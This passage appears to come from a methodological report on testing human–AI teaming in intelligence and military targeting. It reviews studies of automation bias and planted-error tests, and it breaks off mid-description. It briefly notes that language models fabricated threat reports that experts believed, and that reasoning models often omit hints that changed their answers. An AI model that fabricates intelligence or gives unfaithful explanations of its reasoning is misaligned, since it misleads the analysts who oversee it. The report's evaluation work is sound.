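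Time limits affect what a trial can find. A search tool helps most when time is short, and with unlimited time, analysts with and without the tool might reach the same answers. Evaluators can fix the time and compare quality, or set a standard of quality and compare the time needed to reach it. If they fix neither, one group may do better because it worked longer.

As in a blind comparison of written assessments, the people who score the answers shouldn't know who had the tool.

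### Thirty minutes on a sarin attack

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 30 students on a master's course in intelligence at the German armed forces' university in Munich. The students were serving soldiers aged 20 to 33, not experienced analysts. The researchers excluded one student for technical reasons, which left 14 with AI and 15 without.

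Both groups got the same 50 news articles and had to brief a commander on the sarin attack that killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force, while Syria, Russia and Iran said Syrian bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful, but all 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a simple keyword search couldn't pick out the useful ones.

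The AI group used a demonstration tool called deepCOM, which answered questions asked in ordinary language and cited its sources. It also summarised articles and marked names, places, organisations and times in the text (named entity recognition). The other group used the same interface, but with a keyword search, the opening words of each paragraph instead of summaries, and no marking.

Participants had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions and cite a source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. Seven experienced military analysts did the same tasks without AI or a time limit, and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Their answers served as the reference.

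The table includes the effect size, d, calculated from the published figures. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points on the 21 questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 1.07 |
| Average distance from the experts' probability ratings (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.73 |

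The AI group did much better on the questions, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The result for probabilities is weaker. Nitzl and colleagues report p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but a standard t-test on their published averages gives about 0.06. The AI group was no more confident than the other group, so there is no sign here that the tool made people overconfident.

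AI helped most with questions that had short factual answers, such as who controlled the area. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference on three of the seven sets of questions, which mostly needed longer arguments. They concluded that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. That may be true, but the AI group also scored higher on those three sets, with effect sizes of about 0.3 to 0.45, which the trial was too small to detect. Two of those three sets also came late in the test, when both groups were running out of time.

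The article also suggests that AI can save time, because the AI group took 30 minutes and the experts nearly four hours. This comparison can't show that AI saves time, since the group without AI also had 30 minutes and the experts had no reason to hurry.

The trial had no AI-alone condition, although the researchers could have entered the 21 questions into deepCOM and scored its unedited answers. The tool would have failed at least two of the questions. One was which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack. The correct answer was none, but the AI search always returned a passage that seemed to answer the question.

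Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) said in a preprint of the study that Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, built deepCOM. One of the four authors worked there. The published article lists that author's employer but describes deepCOM only as a proprietary tool, and declares that the authors had no commercial or financial relationships that could be seen as a conflict of interest. Random assignment and outside experts' answers limit how far a developer can influence the result. But someone still had to score answers that participants wrote in their own words, and the article doesn't say whether the scorers knew which group each answer came from.

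### How many analysts a trial needs

For a trial with two separate groups, evaluators can estimate the required size with a simple rule:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power).

| True effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 400 |
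| 0.5 (medium) | 64 |
| 0.8 (large) | 25 |
| 1.0 | 16 |

With 15 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only an effect of about d = 1 or larger. If deepCOM's true effect were 0.5, such a trial would produce a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Any significant benefit would also be exaggerated, because with groups this small an observed effect must be about 0.76 or more to be significant. The 95% confidence interval around the German result runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.9, so the tool's real benefit could be anywhere from modest to very large.

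Evaluators need fewer analysts if each one works both with and without the tool. They then need about 16 × (1 − r) / d² analysts, where r is the correlation between an analyst's two scores and d is the standardized effect size. If r is 0.5, about 32 analysts are enough to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), compared with 128 split into two groups.

Even 32 analysts is a lot for a specialist unit, and only six took part in the LATIS study. Giving those six more cases would measure their performance more precisely, but would reveal little about how other analysts would do. Agencies with similar work could run the same trial and pool the results. Large companies can find enough participants more easily. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble that randomly assigned 791 professionals to develop product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs.

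### A terrorism puzzle with an answer key

Evaluators can avoid uncertainty about the truth by inventing a case. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. They compared its work with that of novices hired online for an earlier study. The answer key listed the relevant facts and 15 hypotheses. The table shows how many of each the novices and the model found. The numbers in brackets count those given in full detail.

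| | Facts | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 17 (17) | 4 (4) |
| GPT-4, asked for hypotheses directly | 6 (0) | 10 (6) |
| GPT-4, led through the task in steps | 9 (5) | 3 (3) |

When asked directly for hypotheses, GPT-4 found more than twice as many as the novices, but it gave little of the evidence behind them. One answer described a record of cheques drawn on a named man's account only as "financial ties" to him. The plot was still clear, but the answer left out the bank and account number, which an investigator would need.

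The scoring also favours long lists. It counts how many correct hypotheses someone found but not how many wrong ones they proposed, so a model that suggested every possible plot would get full marks. Evaluators should count the wrong hypotheses too, because investigators would have to follow them up.

Li and colleagues suggest that people could gather the facts and a model could then combine them. The results make that plausible, but nobody in the study worked with GPT-4, so it remains untested. The study was preliminary, used a single case, and compared an old model with members of the public, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would compare with professional analysts.

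### Incident summaries at Google

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The participants were 18 security analysts at Google who investigate malware, phishing and similar incidents, and 12 of them had at least ten years' experience. At the end of an investigation, they write a short summary for colleagues, auditors and lawyers. The study used 50 real incidents and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024.

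Fifteen of the analysts compared Gemini's summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time, shown in random order. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They pointed out factual errors by Gemini in 42% of them and missing details in 35%.

In the next stage, analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and produced another 75 by editing Gemini's drafts. Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier stages then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%.

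Gemini alone did worse than people, and the edited drafts did better. This apparent complementarity may partly reflect how the originals were written. Analysts wrote them during their normal work, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the people editing drafts had instructions listing what a good summary should contain. The 67 summaries written from scratch with the same instructions would have been a fairer comparison, but the two reviewers did not rate them. The reviewers also chose the summary they preferred and did not count the errors left in each.

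Analysts took 250 seconds on average to edit an AI draft and 310 to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208). Of the 13 analysts who answered a final survey, five thought AI drafts led to better summaries, five thought starting from scratch did, and three saw no difference. One valued writing summaries because it let them check that the investigation had followed every lead. If analysts skip that check when they start from an AI draft, investigations could get worse while the summaries improve, and a trial that scored only the summaries would not detect it.

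### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

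The effect also depended on the type of task. Combining people and AI lowered performance when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as an analyst does when confirming or rejecting a flag. It slightly improved performance on tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which gave reason to hope that newer systems would work better with people.

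So far, later evidence doesn't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included the AI working alone, so most of these studies can't show whether the person added anything.

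The 2026 figures need some caution. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably at least a year old. Comparing a combination with the better of two measured scores also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because the better score may be partly due to luck.

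In the 2026 data, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. For example, an AI system might translate and rank reports while the analyst judges the sources. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found somewhat better results when participants learned whether their answers had been right, especially if the AI also explained its advice. Analysts rarely get such feedback in daily work, but trainers could provide it using solved cases. Both findings are correlations, and experiments with analysts would have to confirm them.

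The AI-alone score matters more as models get stronger, because people tend to lower the accuracy of a system that is better than they are. Evaluators can keep their test cases and the analysts' unaided answers, and score each new model against them without recruiting anyone. Once a model overtakes the analysts, the agency should repeat the trial of analysts with AI. That trial should include known mistakes planted in the AI's output, because the average score doesn't show whether analysts are correcting the tool's mistakes or overruling it when it is right.

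## Measuring how analysts respond when the AI is wrong

A tool that is right 80% of the time gives an analyst wrong advice in one case in five. An analyst who resists the tool's mistakes and one who follows them can get the same total score. To tell them apart, evaluators need to know what each analyst thought before seeing the advice.

### Too much reliance and too little

People can follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or less than it warrants (algorithm aversion), and either error can be fatal. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, and that crews habitually left the automated settings on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example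 of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a false link between two crimes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a reviewer may never open the posts a tool has left unflagged. Most experiments measure only errors of commission, because it is easier to record what people do with a wrong answer than what they overlook when the system gives no answer.

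### How a planted-error test works

The analyst studies a case with a known answer and records an initial judgement. The evaluator then shows the AI's advice, which contains a planted error in some cases, and the analyst gives a final judgement. Comparing the two judgements shows which way the advice moved the analyst, and checking them against the known answer shows whether the change was an improvement.

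Each case should come with correct advice for half the analysts and wrong advice for the other half. Otherwise the planted errors might fall on the hardest cases. Analysts should also reassess some cases without advice, since people sometimes change their minds simply because someone asks them again.

The best planted errors copy mistakes the tool has made. If it tends to misdate events, testers can change "since March" to "since January" in a draft and see which analysts open the cited report. An absurd error would make analysts look better at catching mistakes than they are. An error that nobody could detect from the available material is not useful, because an analyst who follows it has done nothing unreasonable.

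The proportion of wrong advice in a test also affects how often analysts miss errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. So a test in which half the advice is wrong will probably put analysts on guard and understate how often they would miss the rare mistakes of a good tool. But if only 2% of the advice is wrong, one analyst would have to review 1,000 cases to encounter 20 errors. Evaluators can instead divide the cases among many analysts. For example, if 40 analysts each review 50 cases, including one with wrong advice, the test yields 40 observations at a realistic error rate.

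Analysts who are asked for a first answer may defend it when they see the AI's advice. The procedure also differs from daily work, where many tools show their output before the analyst has formed a view. Evaluators can check for this by giving a separate group the advice from the start, without recording a first answer. If that group does worse on the cases with wrong advice than analysts who work without any advice, the advice has misled them.

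### One hundred cases

Suppose an analyst judges 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 70 right alone, while the AI gets 80 right. The table sorts the cases by who was right at the start.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Analyst wrong at first | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The advice can change the result only where the two disagree. In 12 cases the analyst is right and the AI contradicts them, and the analyst gives way in 6. In 22 cases the AI offers a correction, and the analyst adopts 14. In the 8 cases where both are wrong, the advice merely confirms the mistake. The final score is therefore

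70 − 6 + 14 = 78

which is better than the analyst alone and worse than the AI alone. Evaluators can calculate two reliance rates from the same numbers:

reliance on correct advice = corrections adopted / corrections offered = 14 / 22 ≈ 64%

self-reliance against wrong advice = correct answers kept / correct answers contradicted = 6 / 12 = 50%

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This would bring both rates to 100% and the final score to 92, but no higher, because nothing alerts the analyst to the 8 mistakes they share with the AI. The analyst and AI together beat the AI alone only if the correct answers the analyst keeps outnumber the corrections they refuse. Here the analyst kept 6 correct answers and refused 8 corrections, so the pair scored two points lower than the AI alone.

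Both rates are necessary, as three other analysts with the same first answers and the same AI advice illustrate.

| Analyst | Correct answers kept (of 12) | Corrections adopted (of 22) | Answers changed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 6 | 14 | 20 | 78 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 78 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 32 | 78 |
| D | 12 | 20 | 20 | 90 |

Analyst B keeps every correct answer but rejects most of the AI's corrections. Analyst C gives up every correct answer that the AI contradicts. Although they score the same, B needs a reason to trust the tool, while C needs a reason to check it. Analysts A and D change the same number of answers, but their final scores differ by 12 points, so the number of changed answers is a poor measure of whether the advice helped.

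Analyst A's main problem is telling good advice from bad. When A and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 22 of 34 cases (65%) and A follows it in 20 (59%), so A's overall level of trust is about right. But if A had picked those 20 cases at random, the score would still have been about 76. A's judgement of when to trust the AI raised the score by only about two cases. Telling A to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would not improve that judgement.

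These rates are also based on few cases. If an analyst keeps 6 of 12 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. One analyst's result on 100 cases is therefore too uncertain for a personnel file, and evaluators should pool results across analysts before they conclude much about a tool.

### Nine countries and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment of this kind on a national security task. In 2022, polling companies recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

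Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using a guide to the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. Then they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds per round. The last five rounds were harder.

After each first answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. This made eight kinds of advice, and participants in a ninth condition got none. Participants who received advice could then change their answer.

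Participants changed their answers to match the advice in 23% of 80,158 trials. The advice was random and there were only two options, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time, and participants may have switched in as many as 46% of those disagreements. They switched most often when the advice came from the well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more readily than the human. Participants with a perfect practice score changed 18% of their answers on the AI's advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

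Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance varies with a person's background in AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer on an AI's advice. The rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. They liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, people with no background distrust AI, those with a little trust it too much, and those with a lot come closest to trusting it the right amount.

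The rise and fall also appear in the raw averages, so the statistical model didn't create them. The top of the curve is based on few people, though. The average index was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions entirely right.

A fall in changed answers is not necessarily an improvement, as analysts A and D showed. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn compared helpful changes, in which correct advice fixed a wrong first answer, with harmful ones, in which wrong advice overturned a right one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were helpful rose from around 50% at the lowest level of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. That supports the idea that background helps people choose when to listen. But the measure leaves out everyone who refused good advice. Analyst A would score 70% on it, and so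 would someone who adopted 7 corrections and dropped 3 correct answers, for a final score of only 74.

### Advice no better than a coin

The experiment's design makes it hard to say how much reliance on the AI was too much. The AI's recommendations were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so any reliance was excessive given its real accuracy. But participants had only a description of the AI to go on, and it was often described as extensively tested, so a good deal of reliance was sensible given what they knew. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a label than of whether they can adjust to a tool's actual error rate.

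The participants who received no advice did not get a chance to revise their answers. Some of the 23% may therefore have been second thoughts unrelated to the advice, which the experiment cannot separate out.

The participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the untimed practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5. People performing this close to chance lose little by taking advice, but an analyst with 15 years of experience in the subject has much more to lose and better grounds for refusing it.

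### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on cadets at the United States Military Academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. For comparison, the researchers used the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

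The cadets changed their answers less and followed wrong advice less often. The paper reports these results in several ways that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Cadets | Public | Trials counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer (paper's tables) | 14% | 23% | All trials with advice, from an AI or a human |
| Changed their answer (paper's text) | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not stated |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
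| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |

The 14% and 23% are the figures to quote for changed answers, because the tables give the number of trials behind them (2,072 for the cadets and 6,254 for the public). The text's lower figures, 6.5% and 11.6%, must leave out some of the trials or some of the changes, because even counting the trials without advice as unchanged answers would reduce the rates only to about 12% and 20%. They may count only the easier rounds or only moves towards the advice, but the paper doesn't say which. In both pairs of figures, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public.

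For automation bias, the last row is the most informative. It covers only trials in which the AI was wrong and the participant could have seen this from the picture. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden. The cadets followed the wrong advice less than half as often. This is still not quite the rate in the worked example, because some participants had already given the wrong answer themselves and so had no correct answer to give up. Cadets were better at the task, so more of them did have a correct answer to give up, and the real difference in self-reliance is probably larger. The comparison also rests on just 20 occasions when a cadet followed wrong AI advice.

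The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. But these percentages seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, only about half of which contained correct advice. If so, around 90% of the people who got correct advice "rejected" it. Many of them must already have had the right answer and kept it, which means they agreed with the AI rather than showing aversion to it. To measure aversion, the researchers would need to count only cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI offered a correction, as in the 22 cases of the worked example.

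Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. They also note that the experiment could not detect errors of omission.

### Three years apart

The two groups differed in their opportunity to use chatbots as well as in their military background. The public answered in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. By May 2025, the cadets had had two and a half years to use chatbots and see them make mistakes.

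Kahn and colleagues argue that the samples are still comparable because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, because the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, and because the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups. The pictures were the same, but the experiment measures what people do with an AI's advice, and three years of using AI could easily affect that. The researchers limited the comparison group to young people because age is related to the use of AI, and the understanding of young people with a university education has probably changed more than most people's since 2022. Kahn and colleagues also assume that training is the most important difference, which the comparison was supposed to test.

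The paper attributes part of the cadets' stronger background in AI to greater exposure since 2022. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, whereas more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. The cadets may have learned this caution at West Point or from seeing chatbots make mistakes, such as inventing references.

Other differences could matter as much as the date. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 72% were male, compared with 43% of the public. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. An untimed matching task with a guide on the screen shouldn't be that hard, so some members of the public may not have been trying.

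The researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, and the cadets' advantage remained. But in that analysis, a person's background in AI had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. This fits poorly with the researchers' preferred explanation, that education about AI moves people along the curve towards better judgement. Something seems to have protected the cadets, possibly military training, selection, motivation or the year they were tested. Running the same test now on civilian students at American universities, for the same small reward, would remove several of these possibilities at little cost.

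### From aircraft to analysis

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect ordinary people to identify aircraft differently from military staff who do it for a living. The West Point results count against that. The cadets were not yet specialists, but they were far more accurate than other people their age and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Given this gap, working analysts may differ from cadets by as much again, but these data don't show in which direction.

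The task somewhat resembles triage, such as checking hundreds of satellite images for a certain type of ship. An analyst doing that also compares shapes against a guide under time pressure, and may see a machine's label beside each image. The task has little in common with assessing whether a garrison will mutiny, because participants had seconds rather than days, two possible answers, no sources to weigh and no colleagues to consult. The analysts who tested LATIS could check the case file when they doubted a link. That might protect them from automation bias, but they might stop checking the file once the tool had been right for a month.

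An agency can still use the experiments as a template, because the before-and-after procedure works with any case that has an answer. One West Point result is also worth testing on analysts. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%, on the text's lower scale), while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-founded confidence, but in the experiment it was misplaced, because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often. People who take such assurances seriously can be misled if they are false, so an agency that tells its analysts a tool has passed its tests should be sure that the tests covered the work they will use it for.

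### Ten experts and fabricated threat reports

Specialists may be misled more easily by a well-written report with no factual basis than by a wrong label on a picture. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, tested such reports on ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters, who search networks for signs of intruders. The participants had 2 to 30 years of experience, with an average of 15.

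Each expert read 56 short reports on cyberattacks, half authentic and half fabricated by a language model, and labelled every one true or fake. The table adds up their 560 judgements.

| | Judged true | Judged fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic reports | 206 (74%) | 74 | 280 |
| Fabricated reports | 220 (79%) | 60 | 280 |

The experts believed the fabricated reports at least as often as the authentic ones. They were right 47.5% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, but that figure counts only the authentic reports they accepted.)

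They did this even though they were looking for fake reports and knew there were some. Analysts reading a feed on an ordinary day have less reason to be suspicious. The study also used a small model from 2019. Current models write far better, so the wording of a report is probably an even poorer guide now to whether it is fake.

The experts, however, could not use a search engine or any other outside source, so they could not check who else had a surprising report or where it came from, as a careful analyst would. The study shows that experienced people can't recognise a fabrication from the text alone, but they might have detected it if they had been able to check other sources. The result is still serious for evaluators, because many review procedures consist of an expert reading a text and approving it, which would not reveal that the sergeant at Port Serin was invented.

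Like analyst A, the experts were willing to believe reports almost regardless of whether they were true. They accepted 76% of everything they read, which would be reasonable, and even cautious, in a workplace where nearly all reports are authentic. They would have scored 74% in an evaluation that included only authentic reports and 21% in one that included only fabrications, and neither score alone would have shown that they were guessing.

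*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, treats this experiment as a warning about every system that collects from open feeds and assumes the material is genuine. It also cites the experiment as an example of how limited human testing is in the field. It singles out three studies with human evaluation, of which two had ten participants and one used three social media posts. The reviewers say the convention is at least 30, though this is a rule of thumb and the number needed depends on the size of the effect. Still, ten people recruited from American defence contractors can't represent analysts in general, and the study needs repeating with current models and with experts who are free to check.

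More than 20 of the studies in the same review name fabricated output as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. The rate was 4% under favourable conditions. Without knowing this rate for their own tool, analysts can't judge how far its accuracy justifies relying on it, and evaluators can't choose a realistic number of errors to plant.

### The Minab school strike

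On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. An internal Pentagon investigation counted 123 children killed. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System, and had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

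The site had once belonged to a military compound. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The Pentagon has not published the full investigation, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack. The head of Central Command has said that people kept final authority over targets.

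If the officials' account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning from the system as a sign that the record was sound. But it's unclear how much automation bias contributed to the failure. The American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for anyone to check, and a planner who used the same database without Maven would have found the same outdated entry. The role of automation bias depends on whether that planner would have looked at a recent satellite image, which showed walls, a playground and sports markings.

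A planted-error test could answer that question for other staff. Evaluators would put outdated records into an exercise, set the software not to flag them, and count how many reviewers with and without the tool ask for a newer picture. The aircraft experiments could not have measured this because their participants always either received a recommendation or had no chance to reconsider.

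## Testing whether explanations help or mislead analysts

If the targeting software had shown planners how old its record of the Minab site was, one of them might have asked for a newer satellite image, which is the kind of check supporters of explanations hope for. But an explanation can also reassure people when it shouldn't. A note that the database listed the site as part of a military compound could have accurately described the basis for the software's output and still encouraged a hurried planner to go ahead.

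### Three premises

The usual argument for explanations has three premises: an explanation shows how the model reached its output, analysts can check that reasoning, and checking it leads them to reject bad advice. Any of these could be false while the other two are true, so evaluators need to test each one separately.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The explanation reveals the model's reasons | The advice stays the same when testers remove all the reasons it gives |
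| Analysts can check those reasons | Analysts with the case files can't tell sound reasons from faulty ones, or need longer than they would to do the case without the tool |
| Checking leads analysts to reject bad advice | Analysts follow wrong advice as often with the explanation as without it |

Many tools already fail on the first premise. Reasoning models, for example, often don't mention a hint that changed their answer.

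Whether the second premise holds depends on what analysts can look up. An analyst can open two burglary files and see whether the thief got in the same way. The Minab planners could have checked the explanation against the database and found that the two matched, because the mistake was in the database itself. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, cite research in which explanations increased overreliance, particularly when people found them hard to verify. Fok and Weld (2024), whom they cite, conclude that explanations rarely enable people working with AI to outperform both people alone and AI alone.

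To test the third premise, evaluators need cases where the advice is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because an explanation might make analysts distrust all advice. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the analyst gave up half of 12 correct answers, adopted 64% of 22 corrections, and scored 78. If explanations reduced those rates to 30% and 40%, the analyst would resist bad advice much better, but the score would fall to about 75.

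Evaluators also need a group that sees the same advice without the explanation, so they can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Another group could see an explanation that looks right but contains no useful information, like a placebo in a drug trial. If that group improves as much as the group given the real explanation, the analysts aren't benefiting from the model's reasons.

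There is also a legal argument for explanations that applies even if they don't improve accuracy. Under the laws of war, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* points out that states regard this as a human judgement, and warns that commanders may not understand how an opaque system works. On this view, commanders need explanations to make the judgement themselves, even if they would approve the same strikes without them. An experiment can't settle whether this view is right, but it can test whether commanders have understood an explanation.

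### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, people who might have to act on such advice. Participants assessed simulated targets using intelligence from either AI or human analysts, according to the plan in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or distrust it because of its limitations.

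In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants distrusted AI. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, is more cautious, saying that explanations reduced the aversion to AI and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations.

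Neither account mentions recommendations that participants could have recognised as wrong. Both describe how willing participants were to approve strikes, which doesn't show whether they approved the right ones. The table shows why this matters, using invented figures for an AI system that recommends 100 strikes, of which 60 are sound and 40 are mistakes.

| | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
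|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| With an explanation that helps | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| With an explanation that misleads | 35 | 20 | 55 |

In both of the last two rows, the explanation makes people more willing to accept the AI's advice, but in one it more than halves the number of mistaken strikes and in the other it adds eight. A study that measures only approval can't show whether people were right to accept the advice.

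Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but a comparison between sources shows only that participants trusted AI less than they trusted officers. They could have trusted both too much. Preferring officers is not necessarily a bias either, because it would be sensible if officers made fewer mistakes. Researchers would need to know how accurate each source was before calling either the trust in AI or the preference for officers excessive.

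The subject of the added detail also matters. Details about the target would have given participants more evidence for the strike, so they would reasonably have felt surer, whoever supplied them. If the detail instead described how the system had reached its recommendation, the experiment was closer to a test of explanations as the three premises describe them.

Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will rubber-stamp an AI system's targets, that few have tested this, and that research should now look for the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less. The experiments support this modest argument and are good evidence against the claim that military staff always defer to machines. Unlike most studies of reliance, they tested people in the profession concerned.

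These results are weaker evidence about war, because participants were answering an experimental survey and their choices could not kill anyone. After the Minab strike, officials said some staff had relied too heavily on AI, the opposite of how the participants behaved. Workload might account for part of the difference. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. One person reviewing those 50 over eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each, including any time spent checking the explanation.

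### Wrong advice about illegal posts

Sekwenz and colleagues used cases with known answers and deliberately gave some participants wrong advice. They studied compliance reporting under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and requires users to give reasons. The researchers recruited 489 members of an online panel in Germany and kept 450, whose average age was 31, for the analysis. Each participant viewed a mock social media feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones.

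The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, hate speech or drug sales, and the researchers adapted them from German court cases. Participants had to choose the legal provision that a post broke, mark the evidence, explain their reasons and recommend what the platform should do. The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups, each with 150 people after exclusions:

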